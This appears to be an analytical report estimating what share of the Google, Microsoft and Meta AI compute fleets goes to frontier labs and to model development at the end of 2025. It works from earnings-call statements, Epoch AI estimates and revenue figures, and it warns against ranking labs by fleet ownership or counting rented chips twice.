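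The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reported that Google's researchers were queueing for TPUs, and that some had left as compute became harder to get. It cited the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who described a system that allocates compute by managers' seniority. This is evidence that DeepMind wanted more compute than it had. It is weaker evidence of DeepMind's share of the fleet, since researchers can face a queue even if most of the fleet is training one large model such as Gemini 4.

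### The GPUs Google rents from SpaceX

Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for the 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, that it rents from SpaceX from October 2026. With about 730 hours in a month, the price is:

$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730) ≈ $4.50 per H100e-hour

That is more than three times the $1.34 that Epoch AI assumed for Meta's rented compute at the end of 2025. GPU rental prices had risen only about 30% in early 2026, so Google appears to be paying a large premium to get capacity quickly.

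SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that Ashkenazi described outside capacity as a "bridging strategy" until Google could build more of its own. Google planned to use more of this capacity in the third quarter, before the SpaceX agreement was due to start, so SpaceX may not be the only supplier.

The rented chips probably serve Cloud customers. Pichai said that these short-term deals were helping Google support some very large customers, and that it would accept a high cost for a few months to win years of profitable business. Ashkenazi expected the cost to reduce Google Cloud's profit margin, which also suggests that the capacity is for Cloud, because Google records DeepMind's training costs elsewhere in its accounts.

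The rented GPUs' effect on DeepMind's share of the fleet depends on how Google uses its own hardware, which can't be determined from the contract. If 280,000 H100e serving only Cloud customers were added to the fleet as it stood at the end of 2025, DeepMind's share would fall from 46% to about 42%. If the rented GPUs instead allowed Google to keep an equal amount of its own computing power for DeepMind, the share would rise to 50%.

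## How Microsoft divides its fleet between Azure, Copilot and research

Microsoft has told investors which uses get priority for its new GPUs, but not how many GPUs each use gets. Its cloud business, Azure, rents computing power to outside customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its Copilot assistants answer questions, draft documents and write code. Its research teams develop new products and its own MAI (Microsoft AI) models.

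Microsoft owned nearly 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. If its fleet tripled that year, as the world's stock did, and chips took three months to install, about 2.7 million were running. The figure would be 3 million if installation took six weeks and 2 million if it took six months. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that in its largest regions it had cut the time between a GPU's delivery and its first use by nearly half in a year.

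### Copilot first, Azure last

On an earnings call on 28 January (Microsoft 2026), an analyst said investors were worried that capital expenditure was growing faster than they had expected and Azure perhaps more slowly. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, replied that Azure's growth depended on how much capacity the company allocated to it. She said new GPUs went first to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs, and to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Research and product teams, including the AI specialists Microsoft had been hiring, came next, and Azure got "the remainder".

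As with Google, Microsoft's order of priority doesn't show what share of new GPUs each use gets. Azure, which comes last, would get 70 of every 100 new GPUs if Copilot needed 10 and research needed 20, but 20 if Copilot and research each needed 40.

Microsoft may also apply this order of priority loosely. Earlier on the same call, Hood described balancing Azure, Copilot, research and the replacement of old equipment, without ranking them. She also said efficiency gains had let Microsoft move some existing capacity to Azure during the quarter. Customers had already signed contracts for many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, so it could apply the order only to the rest.

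Copilot's share of the fleet may not be growing, even though it has priority. Microsoft 365 Copilot had 15 million paid seats in January 2026 and more than 30 million in July. Over the same months, Microsoft quadrupled the amount of Copilot work its hardware could do in a given time. Conversations per user nearly doubled over a full year. Even if that whole increase had come in those six months, the total number of conversations would have grown about fourfold, no faster than the hardware's output. Longer tasks could still have increased demand for chips, since an agent that works through many steps needs far more computing than a short answer.

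### What "over 40" implies

Azure's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 39% higher than a year earlier. Hood told investors that growth would have been "over 40" if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. The difference gives a rough idea of how many GPUs went to Copilot and research instead.

To convert it into chips, one needs to know how much revenue a percentage point of growth represents. Microsoft first reported Azure's quarterly revenue in October 2026. It was $33.2 billion for the September quarter, up 48%, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Growth in the September quarter of 2025 had been 40%, Microsoft reported at the time. Working backwards:

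- September 2025 quarter: $33.2 billion ÷ 1.48 ≈ $22.4 billion
- September 2024 quarter: $22.4 billion ÷ 1.40 ≈ $16 billion
- One percentage point of growth on that base: about $0.16 billion

Hood was comparing the December quarters, and Azure was a little larger by December 2024, so a point may have been worth $0.17 billion. Microsoft also renamed the measure in 2026 from "Azure and other cloud services" to "Azure", and the two may not cover exactly the same services.

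At $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price Epoch AI used for Meta's rented compute, and with 2,190 hours in a quarter:

$0.16 billion ÷ ($1.34 × 2,190) ≈ 55,000 H100e

That is about 2% of Microsoft's running fleet. It is roughly the minimum that Copilot and research could have received, because "over 40" has no upper limit. Rounding could make the minimum smaller. If 39% was really 39.4% and "over 40" meant 40.1%, the gap was 0.7 points, or about 38,000 H100e.

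The result also depends on when the chips came online. A GPU that started running in mid-November could have earned revenue for only half of the December quarter. If equal numbers came online in each of the two quarters, at a steady pace, those from the first quarter could have run throughout the second, and those from the second for half of it on average. Together they could have run for 75% of the available hours, so each point of growth would represent about 73,000 H100e instead of 55,000.

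If Microsoft's running fleet tripled during 2025 to reach 2.7 million, about 1.1 million H100e came online in the second half. This is how much of that Copilot and research would have received for different readings of "over 40":

| Azure growth with all the new GPUs | Extra revenue | H100e that went elsewhere | Share of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.16 billion | 73,000 | 7% |
| 42% | $0.48 billion | 218,000 | 20% |
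| 45% | $0.96 billion | 436,000 | 40% |
| 50% | $1.76 billion | 800,000 | 73% |

"Over 40" is consistent with every row in the table, but a figure in the low forties seems more likely. Hood was answering a complaint that Azure was growing too slowly, so she had good reason to give the highest number she could, and she would probably have said 50% if that had been the figure. A figure in the low forties would mean that Azure got most of the new GPUs even though it was last in priority.

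A different price per GPU-hour could change this conclusion. If Azure earned twice as much per hour, for example by selling access to models instead of renting out bare chips, the same revenue would represent half as many GPUs, and Azure's share would be smaller. At half the assumed price, a growth rate of 45% would mean that Copilot and research received 80% of the new chips.

In July 2026, Hood said that strong use of GitHub Copilot had helped Azure's results, so Microsoft counts at least some of GitHub Copilot's revenue as Azure's. If it already did so in January, moving a GPU from GitHub Copilot to an outside customer would have removed some Azure revenue as well as adding some. The extra growth would then represent more chips than the table suggests.

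Even a precise answer would cover only two quarters of new GPUs and would combine Copilot with research, so it wouldn't show how much of the fleet Microsoft was using to develop its own models.

### Microsoft's models and everyone else's

Frontier work on Microsoft's hardware can mean Microsoft's work on its own MAI models or the work OpenAI and Anthropic do on capacity they rent from Azure. Only the MAI work belongs in Microsoft's lab share, but OpenAI and Anthropic's work probably uses much more compute.

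Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in January that running OpenAI's models for the Copilots was one of the company's highest-volume workloads. Copilot, the use that Hood put first, is therefore partly frontier inference, although it is separate from both Microsoft's own frontier development and OpenAI's use of rented chips. Reading her order as products first and frontier models later would misclassify a lot of hardware.

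MAI models have begun to take over some of this work. In April, Microsoft (2026) said the models were generating images in Bing and PowerPoint. By July, millions of developers had used MAI-Code-1-Flash in GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft had announced more than a dozen new models for images, speech, coding and security, including its first reasoning model, MAI Thinking 1.

None of these is clearly a frontier model. In July, Nadella contrasted MAI-Code-1-Flash with the "frontier capabilities" of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He also described a security system in which a small MAI model did 90% of the tasks and a frontier model did the other 10%. By that standard, Microsoft's compute for its own frontier models could be close to zero, even if its lab is large. Counting everything the lab does, as Epoch AI does for Meta, would give a higher figure.

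Replacing another company's model with an MAI model can also reduce the number of GPUs needed for the same work. Microsoft reported that MAI-Voice-2-Flash had cut GPU costs in Dynamics 365, its business software, by 89%. If cost follows the number of chips, work that used to occupy 100 GPUs now occupies 11. The switch would add those 11 to Microsoft's lab share and free the other 89 for other uses. Growing use of MAI models in Microsoft's products could therefore raise its lab share surprisingly little.

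Microsoft's executives didn't give the size of the MAI team's clusters on either the January or the July call. They said more about Maia 200, an accelerator that Microsoft designed and began using in January. The company planned to use it first for inference and synthetic data generation for its superintelligence team, and for inference for Copilot and Foundry, the service through which Azure customers use AI models. The chip was running in Iowa and Arizona by April, and by July it was serving both OpenAI and MAI models.

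Epoch AI's total for Microsoft excludes Maia chips, so it leaves out some of the computing power used by Microsoft's lab. Maia 200 can perform more than 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. If it is half as fast with 8-bit numbers, as is common, each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e. Microsoft didn't say on those calls how many it had, but 100,000 chips, for example, would add 250,000 H100e, or 9% of the running fleet. Only part of that would go to Microsoft's lab, since OpenAI's models also run on Maia.

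Data-centre announcements are no better guide to the MAI team's share. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so that they can work together. Nadella said their design suited large-scale training, but he didn't say who would do the training, and OpenAI needs such sites at least as much as Microsoft's own researchers do.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as customers

Microsoft discloses more about the money it receives from OpenAI than about the chips OpenAI uses. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. That includes revenue-sharing payments as well as charges for computing.

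How important this makes OpenAI depends on the comparison:

| OpenAI's share of Microsoft's | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue ($331 billion) | Fiscal 2026 | 7% |
| Cloud revenue ($214 billion) | Fiscal 2026 | up to 11% |
| Azure revenue (just over $100 billion) | Fiscal 2026 | up to 24% |
| Contracted future revenue ($625 billion) | December 2025 | 45% |
| AI revenue | Estimate from August 2026 | about 70% |

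The second and third rows are maximums because some of the $24.1 billion may fall outside cloud or Azure revenue. The last row comes from an analysis of Microsoft's filings that Corden (2026) reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

The 11% is consistent with Hood's July 2026 statement that nearly 90% of the year's cloud revenue came from customers outside "frontier model companies". OpenAI's payments could account for almost all of the remaining revenue. If "nearly 90%" meant 88%, frontier companies paid about $26 billion, of which Anthropic and any others paid less than $2 billion, unless some of OpenAI's payments weren't cloud revenue.

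OpenAI mainly buys AI computing, so its share of Microsoft's accelerators is almost certainly larger than its share of Microsoft's cloud revenue. That revenue also includes hundreds of millions of Microsoft 365 subscriptions, most of which pay for email, documents and storage on ordinary servers, and Azure sales of database and website hosting that needs no accelerators. The revenue share is therefore not evidence that frontier companies use about 10% of Microsoft's accelerators.

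The 45% has a different problem, because it measures future sales. In January 2026, Microsoft had signed contracts for $625 billion of products and services that it hadn't yet delivered, including about $281 billion for OpenAI. At the rate it paid in fiscal 2026, OpenAI would take almost twelve years to spend that much, so its payments will have to rise steeply. Much of the money will pay for chips that Microsoft hadn't yet installed, or perhaps even ordered. The $625 billion also includes office software and leaves out the GPUs that Microsoft keeps for its own research.

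Frontier companies' share of Microsoft's contracted revenue can also change even if Microsoft reallocates no chips. Contracted revenue rose 84% in the year to June 2026, from about $368 billion to $678 billion, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. Even if none of the 2025 total came from OpenAI, other customers' contracts could have grown to no more than $461 billion, so OpenAI still accounted for at least 32% of the 2026 total. Hood said that all the growth in the June quarter came from customers other than frontier companies, so the frontier companies' share must have fallen, though their use of Microsoft's GPUs may well have increased in the same months.

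AI revenue excludes email and databases, but each user's share of it can still differ from its share of compute. Research GPUs earn nothing directly, and a Copilot subscription's revenue per chip can vary widely with how heavily people use it. For example, OpenAI could provide 70% of AI revenue while using 40% of the accelerators, if Microsoft's researchers used another 30% and brought in no revenue.

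Anthropic's share of the fleet is smaller. It made a large commitment to Azure in November 2025, too late to affect the year-end fleet much. Microsoft also uses Claude in Copilot's Researcher agent and offers it through Foundry, where the chips that serve it count towards Anthropic's compute.

### What changed in October 2026

Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the September 2026 quarter (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*), up from an average of $6 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026. This was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and, if all of it counted as Azure revenue, 30% of Azure's.

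On the October call, however, Nadella played down this kind of business. He said he wanted a broad range of customers rather than "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft would still take large orders if the price was right. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reported that Nadella had made a similar case a year earlier, when he said Microsoft had to pay for its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run. He added that he felt better the day after turning some business down.

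These remarks are evidence of how Microsoft wants to use its fleet, but the revenue is better evidence of how it was using the fleet. Microsoft can turn down new orders from frontier labs while supplying more computing under contracts it has already signed. Its *FY27 Q1* results show that contracted revenue was almost unchanged at $677 billion, even as OpenAI's quarterly payments reached their new high.

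### Bounds for the end of 2025

OpenAI's payments can give a rough lower bound on its use of Microsoft's chips. The fleet estimate is for the end of 2025, the midpoint of fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026). If all $24.1 billion had bought accelerator time at $1.34 per H100e-hour, OpenAI would have used an average of 2.05 million H100e. That is too high, because Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had only 1.74 million from all its suppliers. Either some of the money paid for other things or the price was higher.

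Suppose, cautiously, that only half of the payments were for accelerators and that the price was twice as high:

$12.05 billion ÷ ($2.68 × 8,760) ≈ 510,000 H100e

That is about 19% of the 2.7 million H100e that Microsoft was probably running. If Microsoft had supplied all of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e from its own fleet, OpenAI's share would have been 64%. The true share was lower, because OpenAI had other suppliers and Microsoft was renting some of the capacity it passed on.

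Microsoft's accounts offer a way to limit the research share. The company records the cost of research computing as an operating expense. Its margins imply that operating expenses were about $17 billion in the December 2025 quarter, and Hood said they had risen 5%, or about $0.8 billion. She attributed the increase to research computing, AI staff and a write-down in the gaming business. If all of it had gone on computing, at half of Epoch AI's rental price because Microsoft doesn't pay itself a profit:

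$0.8 billion ÷ ($0.67 × 2,190) ≈ 545,000 H100e

Research teams also had some GPUs a year earlier, when the running fleet was about 0.9 million H100e. If they had a third of those, their total at the end of 2025 could have reached 845,000 H100e, or 31% of the fleet. The true total could exceed this rough ceiling if Microsoft cut other expenses and spent the savings on research computing, or if its cost per hour was lower. The estimate covers every research team, so the MAI team's share should be smaller.

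The remaining category is the hardware Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. The high estimate for this category is 435,000 H100e, or 16% of the running fleet. This may not include the chips that run those models for Copilot.

| Use of the running fleet | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| All of Microsoft's research, including MAI | above 0% | about 30% |
| OpenAI's own work | about 20% | about 65% |
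| OpenAI's models sold by Microsoft | above 0% | about 16% |

The three shares can't all be at the top of their ranges, because they would add up to more than the whole fleet. OpenAI's lower bound falls to 17% if the fleet has 3 million H100e running, and its upper bound rises to 87% if it has 2 million.

The share of Microsoft's AI compute that goes to its own frontier models could defensibly be put anywhere from almost nothing to about 30%. The lower part of that range is more plausible because the upper limit includes so much other research. If frontier models from any developer are counted, a share of at least about a fifth is defensible.

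Applying the same cautious assumptions to OpenAI's $10 billion in the September 2026 quarter gives about 850,000 H100e, two-thirds more than the lower bound for the end of 2025. Microsoft's fleet has also grown, so OpenAI's share of it could have risen or fallen. Microsoft added another gigawatt of capacity in the June quarter alone, for ordinary servers as well as accelerators.

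## How much of a lab's compute goes to developing models

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use part of their compute to serve finished models. To estimate how much of a company's fleet develops new ones, an analyst has to multiply once more:

development share = lab share × fraction of the lab's compute used for research and training

Google and Meta don't publish the fraction of their compute that goes to developing models, so estimates usually use OpenAI's, which was about half in 2025. Microsoft's estimate doesn't need this step because the upper limit of about 30% for its research teams comes from research expenses, which already exclude the chips that serve customers.

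### How OpenAI divides its compute

OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI attributes roughly $8 billion of that to research and development, which corresponds to about 900,000 of the 1.74 million H100e OpenAI had at the end of the year.

The fraction was higher in 2024. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two, so it doubled that figure to $2 billion. Research and training then made up $5 billion of $6.8 billion, or 74%. The fraction would be 69% without the adjustment and 77% if OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years. The reported figures all come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

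Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of it. Epoch AI allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per hour. Taking the geometric middle of each range:

63,000 × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Even with every input at its highest value, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on computing for development. The rest of that spending went to experiments and other development work.

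Development's share may have been more than half in 2025. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* cites audited accounts, which the Financial Times also verified, showing that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for "cost of revenue", the expense of providing its products. If both amounts paid only for computing, 64% went to development. The $6.05 billion may also include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, in which case development's share of the computing was higher. These payments leave out OpenAI's other suppliers, which may have done a different mix of work. In an analysis of whether AI companies can make a profit, Epoch AI assumed that 40% of OpenAI's compute went to inference, which would leave 60% for development.

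Other developers also spend at least half of their compute budgets on development. The 2025 figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai come from Epoch AI:

| Developer and period | Development | Serving | Development fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (Epoch AI) | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | 50% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft) | $10.59 billion | $6.05 billion | 64% |
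| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

MiniMax and Z.ai had little revenue and few customers to serve, so they are poor comparisons for Google. Anthropic is a better one, although Epoch AI inferred its serving cost from a reported profit margin. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reported that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, still mostly on research and development, with less than a third going to serve customers.

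Development compute also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of post-training, a model generates many answers and learns from how well they score. Researchers also use finished models, including coding agents, to help build new ones. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured this use by what it would cost at OpenAI's public prices. If coding agents took 0.1% of a lab's compute, seven doublings would bring them to about 13%, assuming that prices and total compute stayed the same. This inference is the same kind of work as answering customers, but it counts as development because it is used to build models.

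### Why Google and Meta may differ

Google serves Gemini to an unusually large number of people through Search, the Gemini app and Cloud, so the share of DeepMind's compute that goes to developing models could be lower than OpenAI's.

Epoch AI's central estimates for Google allow a rough check. They put DeepMind and its models at 1.57 million H100e, including 0.60 million that serve Gemini to Cloud customers. That leaves 0.97 million for everything else, so development can take at most 62% of the lab's total. If it takes exactly half, or about 790,000 H100e, only 180,000 are left for the Gemini app and all the AI features in Search, while OpenAI used nearly five times as many for serving.

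Google might manage with so few chips if most search summaries come from small models. Patel and colleagues also found in July 2025 that Google's and Meta's AI apps were well behind ChatGPT in both number of users and amount of use. But the small number of chips left for consumers suggests that either DeepMind uses a little less than half its compute for development or Epoch AI's figure for Gemini in Cloud is too high. If Gemini used 20% of Cloud's chips instead of 35%, the lab's total would fall to 1.32 million H100e. If half of that went to development, about 310,000 would be left for consumers, and the development share would be 19%.

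Meta's lab probably had less usage to serve than Google's. At the end of 2025, Google and OpenAI were selling access to their models through an API, but Meta wasn't yet. Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users, but that count includes anyone who asks it one question a month, which takes very little compute. Meta was also rebuilding its lab after a disappointing generation of models, which takes experiments and training long before there is a new model to serve. A development share above half is therefore more plausible for Meta than for Google.

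Epoch AI's totals for both labs include basic research. OpenAI concentrates on general-purpose models, so applying a fraction from OpenAI to those totals will count basic research as model development.

### The calculation for the end of 2025

With a development fraction of one half, the calculation is:

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's compute | 1.58 million H100e | 996,000 H100e |
| Half of it | 790,000 | 498,000 |
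| Company's compute | 3.42 million running | 1.81 million running or rented |
| Development share | 23% | 28% |

Leaving Meta's rented chips out of both numbers gives 26%.

If labs spend 64% of their compute on developing models, as implied by OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, that development would take up 30% of Google's AI compute and 35% of Meta's. If they spend 35%, the shares would be 16% and 19%. By these estimates, Google still had about 60% more development compute than Meta, because its fleet was nearly twice as large.

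### What Alphabet's research spending implies

Alphabet reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities" that consists mainly of shared AI research and development. It began reporting this in 2023, the year DeepMind merged with Google Brain, the company's other large AI research group. The expense was $9.2 billion that year, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $5.4 billion, an annual rate of about $22 billion.

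The total also includes philanthropy, legal costs and some human-resources and finance costs. Epoch AI estimates that AI research alone was costing $15–20 billion a year at the end of 2025. To convert that into chips, one needs to know what part of it paid for computing and how much the computing cost:

H100e = yearly AI research spending × part spent on computing ÷ (cost per H100e-hour × 8,760)

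Since DeepMind mostly uses Google's own TPUs, Epoch AI puts its cost at under $1 per H100e-hour, less than half of what it would cost to rent Nvidia chips. At $1, with half of $17.5 billion going to computing:

$17.5 billion × 50% ÷ ($1 × 8,760) ≈ 1 million H100e

Other plausible inputs give very different results:

| Part spent on computing | $1 per hour | $0.80 per hour | $0.60 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
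| 25% | 0.50 million | 0.62 million | 0.83 million |
| 40% | 0.80 million | 1.00 million | 1.33 million |
| 50% | 1.00 million | 1.25 million | 1.66 million |

Staff costs are the largest unknown, because Alphabet doesn't separate them from computing. OpenAI's research expenses were $19.2 billion in 2025, of which computing made up 42% by Epoch AI's figure, or 55% if all the research payments to Microsoft were for computing. DeepMind's share could well be lower because its TPUs are cheaper. If it bought the same computing as OpenAI at half the price and, like OpenAI, spent $11 billion on staff and everything else, computing would be $4 billion of its $15 billion total, or 27%.

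The bottom-right figure in the table is almost certainly too high. It would take up 97% of the chips that Google doesn't assign to Cloud, leaving almost none for Search, ads, YouTube or the Gemini app. Epoch AI thinks even "over 1 million" may be too high. But Alphabet may charge research closely tied to a product to that product's division, in which case the expense leaves out some of DeepMind's computing.

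A reasonable range is 0.5 to 1.25 million H100e, or 15–37% of Google's running fleet. The 790,000 from the OpenAI comparison falls within this range, but that is weaker support than it looks because Epoch AI had already used Alphabet's research spending to help choose its range for DeepMind's share of the internal chips.

### Meta's known training runs and clusters

Meta doesn't report a comparable research expense, but it has disclosed the size of several training runs and clusters. The table compares them with the 562,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta was running at the end of 2024:

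| Run or cluster | H100s | Share of the end-2024 fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B training run | 16,000 | 3% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth training run | 32,000 | 6% |
| Two clusters of 24,000, announced in 2024 | 48,000 | 9% |
| Frontier cluster built in late 2024 | 100,000 | 18% |

Meta released Llama 3 405B in July 2024, so it trained the model when its fleet was smaller, and the training took more than 3% of that fleet. Behemoth was still in training in early 2025, so the fleet at the end of 2024 is a closer comparison for it.

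Meta's clusters are a better check on the share of its fleet used for development. If Meta used the 100,000-chip cluster entirely for development, that share was at least 18% at the end of 2024. If the two older clusters were separate and also did development work, the minimum rises to 26%. Epoch AI isn't sure whether Meta had merged them into the larger one. Its central estimate for the whole lab was 248,000 H100e, half of which would be 22% of the fleet. The clusters are therefore consistent with the lab using about half its compute for development, though chips in other data centres could raise that fraction. If the lab used 74% for development, as OpenAI did in 2024, the share of Meta's fleet would be about 33%.

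The estimate of 498,000 H100e for the end of 2025 can't be checked in a similar way. It equals the computing power of five such clusters, or about 197,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At 2,090 watts each, including the servers and network, those chips would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. Prometheus, Meta's planned one-gigawatt cluster, would have room for more than twice as many. In July 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Meta's training capacity would grow fast enough to rival OpenAI's, but that doesn't establish how much was working by December.

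Meta said it used thousands of GPUs to train Muse Spark, but that doesn't settle the question either. If they were 10,000 GB200s, they would supply about 25,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the compute Meta was running and renting at the end of 2025.

### Why a single run is a poor guide

The size of a training run is easy to find, but it is easily misused as a measure of how much compute a lab spends developing models. Dividing Behemoth's 32,000 chips by the number in Meta's fleet gives 6%, but this leaves out the experiments before the run and everything else the lab was developing. It also ignores how long the run lasted. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is 63,000 chips for about four months, which is equivalent to 21,000 chips for a full year.

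An analyst could try to correct for both. Suppose that Behemoth's run lasted four months, which is an illustrative figure, and that final runs made up 10% of Meta's development compute, as at OpenAI:

32,000 × (4 ÷ 12) ÷ 10% ≈ 107,000 H100e

That happens to be close to the size of the frontier cluster. But with the 22.6% that Epoch AI found for MiniMax, the result falls to 47,000. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounted for about 40% of the company's estimated final training compute. Without MiniMax's video models, Epoch AI calculated 12.2%, although it still counted the research on those models in the total.

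It is also hard to decide what counts as a final run. According to Patel and colleagues, Meta changed the source of Behemoth's training data and part of the model's design midway through the run. Epoch AI's method counts the runs behind released models, so it would exclude Behemoth, which Meta never released. Yet Meta trained two smaller models that it did release, Maverick and Scout, partly on Behemoth's output. Much of the computing behind a released model can therefore be in a different model's failed run.

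The final training run can shrink even as development compute grows. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had found it could gain more from post-training. Over the same period, OpenAI's development spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

### Reporting the result as a range

Both the lab share and the development fraction are uncertain. A reasonable range for the development fraction is 35% to 70% for either company. The low end allows for heavy use of Gemini, and the high end is close to OpenAI's fraction in 2024. The range is a judgement based on only a few other companies.

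The simplest way to combine the two ranges is to multiply the low ends together and then the high ends. For Google this gives 0.32 × 0.35 ≈ 11% and 0.67 × 0.70 ≈ 47%. That is too wide, because both inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, the ratio between the top and bottom of the combined range is approximately:

combined ratio = exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)²))

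Here *a* is the high end of the lab share divided by its low end, and *b* is the same ratio for the development fraction. For Google, *a* is 2.09 and *b* is 2, so the combined ratio is about 2.75. We divide the central estimate of 23% by the square root of that ratio, 1.66, to get the low end, and multiply by 1.66 to get the high end.

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Lab share, including rented chips for Meta | 46% (32–67%) | 55% (36–82%) |
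| Development fraction | 50% (35–70%) | 50% (35–70%) |
| Development share | 23% (14–38%) | 28% (16–47%) |
| Development compute, H100e | 790,000 (440,000–1.4 million) | 498,000 (270,000–910,000) |

The ranges in the last row are wider because the size of each fleet is also uncertain. For Google, errors in the lab share and the development fraction may partly cancel. If the lab share is high because Cloud customers use a lot of Gemini, the development fraction must be lower, since those chips are all running Gemini for customers. SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepMind's training used roughly 40% of Google's compute is just above the range.

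The fraction of a lab's compute that goes to developing models can change quickly, so an estimate needs a date. OpenAI's fraction went from 74% to perhaps 50% in a year. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You reported that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, more than it had spent on compute in the first half of the year. If most of an increase like this goes to serving new customers, an estimate of the fraction from six months earlier is out of date.

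Assuming DeepMind used 35–70% of its compute for research and training, about 23% of Google's running AI computing power, and plausibly 14–38%, was being used to develop models at the end of 2025. If DeepMind's fraction was 60%, the central estimate would be 28%.

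## What goes wrong when a fleet is read as frontier capacity

At the end of 2025, DeepMind's work used a little under half of Google's running AI compute, and developing models used roughly a quarter. Treating Google's whole fleet as frontier capacity therefore overstates that capacity several times over. Any ranking or world total based on the whole fleet has the same error.

### Rankings by ownership and by use

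Google owned 2.9 times as much computing power as OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but DeepMind used only about 0.9 times as much as OpenAI. Meta goes from ahead of OpenAI to well behind it:

| | H100e owned | Fleet ÷ OpenAI's compute | H100e used by its lab | Lab ÷ OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 2.9 | 1.58 million | 0.9 |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.3 | 996,000 | 0.6 |

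The ranking of the labs by compute used is uncertain. If the errors in Epoch AI's estimates are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of ratios), the chance that DeepMind used more compute than OpenAI is just under 40%, and the chance that Meta's lab did is about 5%. Ranking companies by the compute they own therefore puts Google far ahead of OpenAI when DeepMind and OpenAI are nearly tied, and almost certainly puts Meta and OpenAI in the wrong order.

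*Who Owns the Future?*, an unsigned web page from Visuals for Humans, has a "compute leaderboard" that ranks companies by fleet. It starts with Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and puts xAI and OpenAI "behind them". Ranking the labs by the compute they use would put OpenAI at or near the top. It would also count the chips that OpenAI uses in Microsoft's fleet toward OpenAI instead of Microsoft. By the cautious estimate based on OpenAI's payments, those chips amounted to about 510,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

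Ownership was a much better guide to how much compute xAI, now called SpaceXAI, used. The company owned most of the 615,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates it was using at the end of 2025. Ownership became a less reliable guide in May 2026, when the company's parent, SpaceX, agreed to rent the entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic.

### Chips counted twice

By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its two Colossus data centres, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic was renting about 280,000 of those, which left roughly 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. Crediting SpaceXAI with all 1.4 million while also including the rented chips in Anthropic's total would count the 280,000 H100e twice.

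The error can be much larger in a world total. The five big hyperscalers owned 71% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or about 14.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.93 million. Adding the two figures gives 17.1 million, or 86% of everything sold, but this counts many chips twice. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and the biggest suppliers are among the same five hyperscalers. Only the chips that the two labs rent from other companies, such as CoreWeave, should be added to the 14.2 million.

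Some companies rent chips and then rent them out again, so more than one company can count the same chip. CoreWeave received 72% of its 2025 revenue from a single customer, which Epoch AI thinks is almost certainly Microsoft, and Microsoft supplies rented capacity to its own customers. If one of them is OpenAI, the same chip can appear in CoreWeave's fleet, Microsoft's capacity and OpenAI's compute. Google rents 280,000 H100e from SpaceX and probably uses them to serve its cloud customers, so someone adding up company announcements could count them three times, for a total of 840,000.

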